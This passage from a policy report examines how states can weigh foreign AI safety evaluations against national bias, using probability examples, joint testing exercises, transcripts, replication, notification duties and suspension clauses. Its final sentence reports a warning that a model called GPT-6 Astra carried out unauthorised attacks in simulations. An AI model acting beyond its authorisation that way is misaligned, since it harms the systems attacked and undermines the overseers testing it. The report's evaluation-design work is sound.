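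The breach also changes the example, which assumed that blocking a dangerous model prevents all its harm. Suppose half the harm reaches the state anyway, through attacks from abroad. Blocking every model would then lead to an average loss of 1.85 per model, almost as much as admitting every model. A state that knew the tester was lenient should now admit cleared models and block flagged ones, which would reduce the average loss to 1.54, so even a biased test becomes more useful as blocking prevents less of the harm.

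Adverse findings are also useful to a state that can't block a model. If a foreign institute reports that a new model can break into a common type of server, a ministry can repair or disconnect its servers of that type. The Australian review recommends reducing the use of old technology and limiting the number of internet-facing systems, which would help even against models that no foreign institute has tested.

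### The best case for refusing reliance

A state has a better case for refusing to rely on a foreign evaluation when it controls how people will use the model and can safely wait. For example, a ministry deciding whether an AI agent may operate part of the power grid could bar each agent until local engineers had tested it on a simulated grid. A mistake could be disastrous, and the delay might do little harm.

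Suppose this ministry has no good way to estimate how many dangerous models a foreign evaluator misses. If it ignores clean results, its loss stays at 0.90. If it trusts them, the loss could fall to 0.43 or rise to 1.16. A cautious minister might reasonably choose to ignore them, especially if a law would make the decision to trust them hard to reverse. Ignoring them would also give the ministry a stronger reason to pay for local engineers, who could learn things about its grid that a foreign institute would never test for.

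Some objections to relying on a foreign evaluator would remain even if the evaluator were excellent. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, including AISI and the rules for sentencing software in American courts. Legitimacy, which requires reasons that the people affected can assess, and freedom from others' unchecked power were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or shut down a system. The ability to correct a system seemed to depend more on how well the institution was designed. If that pattern is real, a better-run foreign institute might produce more accurate reports without giving citizens of the states that rely on it much more say. But Rost rated the six cases alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

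Adverse findings from a foreign evaluator are still worth considering. The grid ministry can refuse to accept a foreign clean result as grounds for admitting an agent and still use foreign warnings to decide which of its systems to repair first. It has a much weaker case for refusing to rely on foreign tests of public chatbots that its citizens already use, or of foreign agents that could attack the grid over the internet, because it isn't keeping those out while it waits for a better test.

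## How can a state without its own testers guard against national bias?

A state without its own testers cannot make a foreign evaluator impartial, but it can compare the evaluator's results with those of a tester that has the opposite bias. It can also ask for the test records, repeat some of the tests, and set conditions for accepting the results.

### Combining testers with opposite interests

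Suppose again that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a lenient tester from the developer's home state flags 40% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones. An over-critical tester from a rival state flags 85% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. If both test the same 1,000 models, these are the average results:

| Home tester | Rival tester | Models | Dangerous models | Chance of danger |
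|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 626 | 9 | 1.4% |
| Clean | Adverse | 316 | 51 | 16% |
| Adverse | Clean | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Adverse | Adverse | 39 | 34 | 86% |

For two clean results, the calculation is

(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.15) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.7) ≈ 0.014

The rival's clean result provides most of the reassurance, because the rival looks for reasons to object. For the same reason, its objection is weaker evidence of danger than the home tester's. If only the rival objects, the chance of danger rises from 10% to 16%, compared with 32% if only the home tester objects.

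In the earlier decision example, a state that admitted only the models both testers cleared would lose 0.45 per model on average. That is only slightly more than the 0.43 it would lose with one honest tester, and half the 0.90 it would lose with the lenient tester alone. The state would need a rough idea of how biased each tester is.

American and Chinese institutes are the obvious pair. The method works best for Chinese open-weight models, because both sides can test them fully. A Chinese institute could test only the public version of a closed American model, so a clean result from it would deserve less weight than in this example. The rival also has to clear some models, because its reports would be uninformative if it condemned every foreign one.

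### When testers make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two testers' errors are independent, so the rival is as likely to catch a dangerous model that the home tester missed as any other dangerous model. If the rival missed only models that the home tester also missed, 15 of the 100 dangerous models would pass both tests instead of 9. The chance that a model with two clean results is dangerous would then be 2.4%, which is still low.

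Shared errors do more harm when both testers are lenient. If two testers each miss 60% of dangerous models, together they will miss 36% if their errors are independent, but 60% if they miss the same ones. After two clean results, the chance that a model is dangerous is 4.0% with independent errors and 6.4% with identical ones. A state that admits models with less than a 5% chance of being dangerous would therefore wrongly admit this one if it assumed the errors were independent when they were identical.

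Testers can make the same errors without colluding. They may use the same software or learn methods from each other. If a developer gives two testers only a week with a model, both may miss a danger that takes a month to find.

### The international network

The main forum for comparing government testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten founding members still belong to it.

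The American testing centre founded the network and hosted its San Diego meeting in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the centre takes part to further practices that "reflect American values", and will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, though few say so. A state relying on foreign evaluators should therefore treat the network as a place where governments with different interests compare methods, not as a neutral referee.

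### What the joint exercises found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages, though only the Americans ran the language test. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the mathematics scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and limited answer length. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

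The reading scores differed because the teams had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The Americans had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. A biased tester could, without publishing any incorrect numbers, make a foreign model look nine points worse by putting less work into the prompt.

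Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. Nine members tested whether the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, worked in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. Separately, the UK tested Mistral Large's hacking ability and the United States helped analyse the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

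In the second exercise, human reviewers and the AI model that graded the answers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the AI grader passed 40 of the 81 that the reviewers found unacceptable and failed none that they found acceptable. Two institutes that used this grader would share its leniency, whatever their governments wanted.

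The exercise could also have tested for home bias, because French officials reviewed answers and one of the two models came from Mistral, a French company. But the members anonymised the models' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the French reviewers were more lenient toward the French model.

The third exercise, on AI agents, involved the same nine members. The United States was not listed as a participant, although the teams used the US version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The network published the results at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

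Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered two agents in nine languages. The safer agent behaved acceptably in 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35%. Two automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases and were usually more lenient.

Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models and varied the settings. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Changing the prompt made no significant difference, unlike in the first exercise. The teams found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any team that used the same task would have underestimated the models in the same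 way.

The second exercise had led the network to recommend common testing software, because it saved time and made results easier to compare. But as the mislabelled file shows, a fault in a shared test can mislead everyone who uses it.

Singapore and South Korea tried the opposite approach in a two-country exercise. They agreed on scenarios and grading criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether this changed the findings, as Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, explain. The agents did routine office work, such as handling refunds, and the institutes checked whether they leaked private data along the way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the initial results from 660 runs with three unnamed models:

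| Share of runs that were fully safe | Singapore's test | South Korea's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57% | 35% |
| Model B | 36% | 14% |
| Model C | 14% | 3% |

The institutes attributed the gaps to their different set-ups. If a law had required agents to be fully safe in half of all runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. So a ministry that sees a 20-point gap between American and Chinese tests of the same agent can't conclude that either side is biased.

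However, both institutes ranked the three models in the same order. If an American and a Chinese institute each ranked its own country's models first, that would be better evidence of bias than a difference in scores.

### Asking for transcripts and methods

A transcript records, step by step, what a model did during a test. Together with a description of the method, it shows a relying state how hard the evaluator tried, so it mainly addresses the leniency objection. It also reduces dependence, because the state can examine some of the evidence behind the result.

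Reading transcripts takes a few skilled people, but they don't have to read every transcript. If environment faults affect 13% of failed attempts, a reader who checks 20 failures at random has a 94% chance of seeing at least one fault. The state should choose the sample itself, since an evaluator could pick the runs with the fewest faults.

The state could also ask for a record of how the evaluator developed its prompts. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends documenting each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The record would show whether an evaluator had made, say, 30 attempts to improve an American model's score and two to improve a Chinese model's. But the guide covers only automated tests of models, not the interpretation of results or tests of safeguards,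 where a home state has the most reason to be lenient.

A home state that belongs to the network has some reason to agree, because it has already endorsed the principle. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February 2026 the members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. They left open what evaluators should withhold. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible but withhold details such as dangerous biological data and successful jailbreaks.

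A relying state is more likely to get transcripts from public benchmarks than from weapons tests, which governments have good reasons to keep secret. Transcripts offer little protection against withheld findings, because an evaluator that hides a finding can hide the transcript too.

### Repeating tests on open-weight models

A state can pay a university to repeat some of a foreign evaluator's tests on open-weight models. This also addresses leniency, and it reduces dependence more than reading transcripts does, because the state gains people who can run tests. The evaluator's home state can't easily prevent this testing, though it can refuse to share private test questions.

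The sample has to be large enough. Suppose two honest teams each give a model 100 different tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each one. Their scores will differ by ten points or more about one time in six, by chance. With 400 tasks each, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

Differences in set-up are harder to rule out, but the state can reduce the problem by testing models from both countries. Suppose an American institute scores an American model three points higher than the university does, and a Chinese model six points lower. A fault that affected both models equally would not explain the nine-point gap between these two differences. Either tester's prompts might still suit one model better, so the university should compare code with the institute before accusing it of bias.

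These checks say little about closed models tested with their safeguards off.

### Non-governmental evaluators

METR, an American non-profit, and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether models deceive their users, do not answer to a government that promotes AI exports. They could therefore help guard against leniency that comes from national interest. They might also help guard against the withholding of findings, if their agreements let them publish without a government's approval.

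METR and Apollo both have ties to developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo has published research jointly with OpenAI. Both organisations need developers' cooperation for their most valuable work, though these ties don't prove bias. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence.

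*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, proposes safeguards for evaluators working inside AI companies. Under these safeguards, the companies would not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators would disclose the terms of their access and control what they publish. Companies would also use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

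A relying state could accept only evaluators that meet these conditions. It would still need to check who decides whether an evaluator gets its next contract, since even an evaluator paid a fixed fee has a reason to please the developer. Access alone is not enough either, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) puts it.

Government restrictions can affect private evaluators too. An export order like the one in June 2026, which covered all foreign nationals, would shut out Apollo's British staff as well as AISI's. The home state has some reason to tolerate private evaluators, because they cost it little and reassure foreign customers, but it has less reason to promise never to restrict their access.

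### Duties to notify partners

The most direct answer to withholding is an agreement that requires an evaluator's government to tell its partners about serious findings by a deadline. In the earlier example of an evaluator that finds 80% of dangers but reports only half of them, a clean result lowered the chance of danger from 50% to 38%. If a duty to notify led the evaluator to report 90% of the dangers it found, the same clean result would lower the chance to 22%. The duty would therefore produce more warnings and also make a clean result stronger evidence of safety.

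Governments have accepted such duties for other dangers. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others if radiation from a nuclear accident could seriously affect them. In aviation, the country responsible for an aircraft's design must send essential safety information to countries where it is registered.

The nuclear convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably have a similar exception for findings of military value, the ones a relying state has most reason to worry about. A narrower exception might let a government keep the method secret but require it to name the software or systems at risk.

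The agreement would need to define what counts as a serious finding and name an official who is always available to receive it, to avoid delays like the one after the Medicare breach. Partners would also need a way to find out if the government had failed in its duty, such as an inspector with access to the evaluator's records, or a rule requiring the government to publish later the dates on which it made and shared each finding.

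The US government would be more likely to accept a duty to notify partners if it could secure its own systems first. For example, it could have a 30-day head start, but would have to notify partners by the model's release date if that came sooner. A relying state has few test results to offer in return, but it could promise to promptly report AI attacks on its own systems, which would help the home state's testers.

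### Suspending recognition

A state that gives foreign results legal effect can reserve the right to withdraw it. This mainly answers the dependence objection, because the evaluator's government has less power over a state that can withdraw. It could also discourage leniency if the developer cares about that state's market.

The EU has a comparable power over personal data. Companies may send data freely to countries whose protections the European Commission considers adequate, but the Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend it. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020. Each time, the two sides negotiated a replacement, partly because so many companies depended on the transfers. A small state with no other source of AI tests would find it even harder to go without a foreign evaluator for long.

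A suspension clause therefore needs a fallback, such as a second recognised institute or a local review. Foreign aviation authorities could delay the 737 MAX's return to service because they had the staff to review the aircraft themselves.

A law might also automatically suspend recognition of an evaluator that went 30 days without access to a leading developer's new model, lost its legal mandate to test, or refused to provide transcripts. AISI's 40-day gap in September and October 2026 would have met the first condition. With an automatic rule, a minister would not have to accuse an ally of bias, and the ally would find it harder to lobby against the suspension.

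The relying state can write this clause into its own law without asking the home state. If recognition is part of a trade agreement, however, the home state has reason to resist, because its companies want to know that an accepted test will stay accepted. The two governments might compromise by letting products already on the market stay there while the relying state reviews new ones.

Suspension should apply only to clean results. During AISI's gap, a state could have stopped relying on British tests to admit new models but still acted on AISI's September warning that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.
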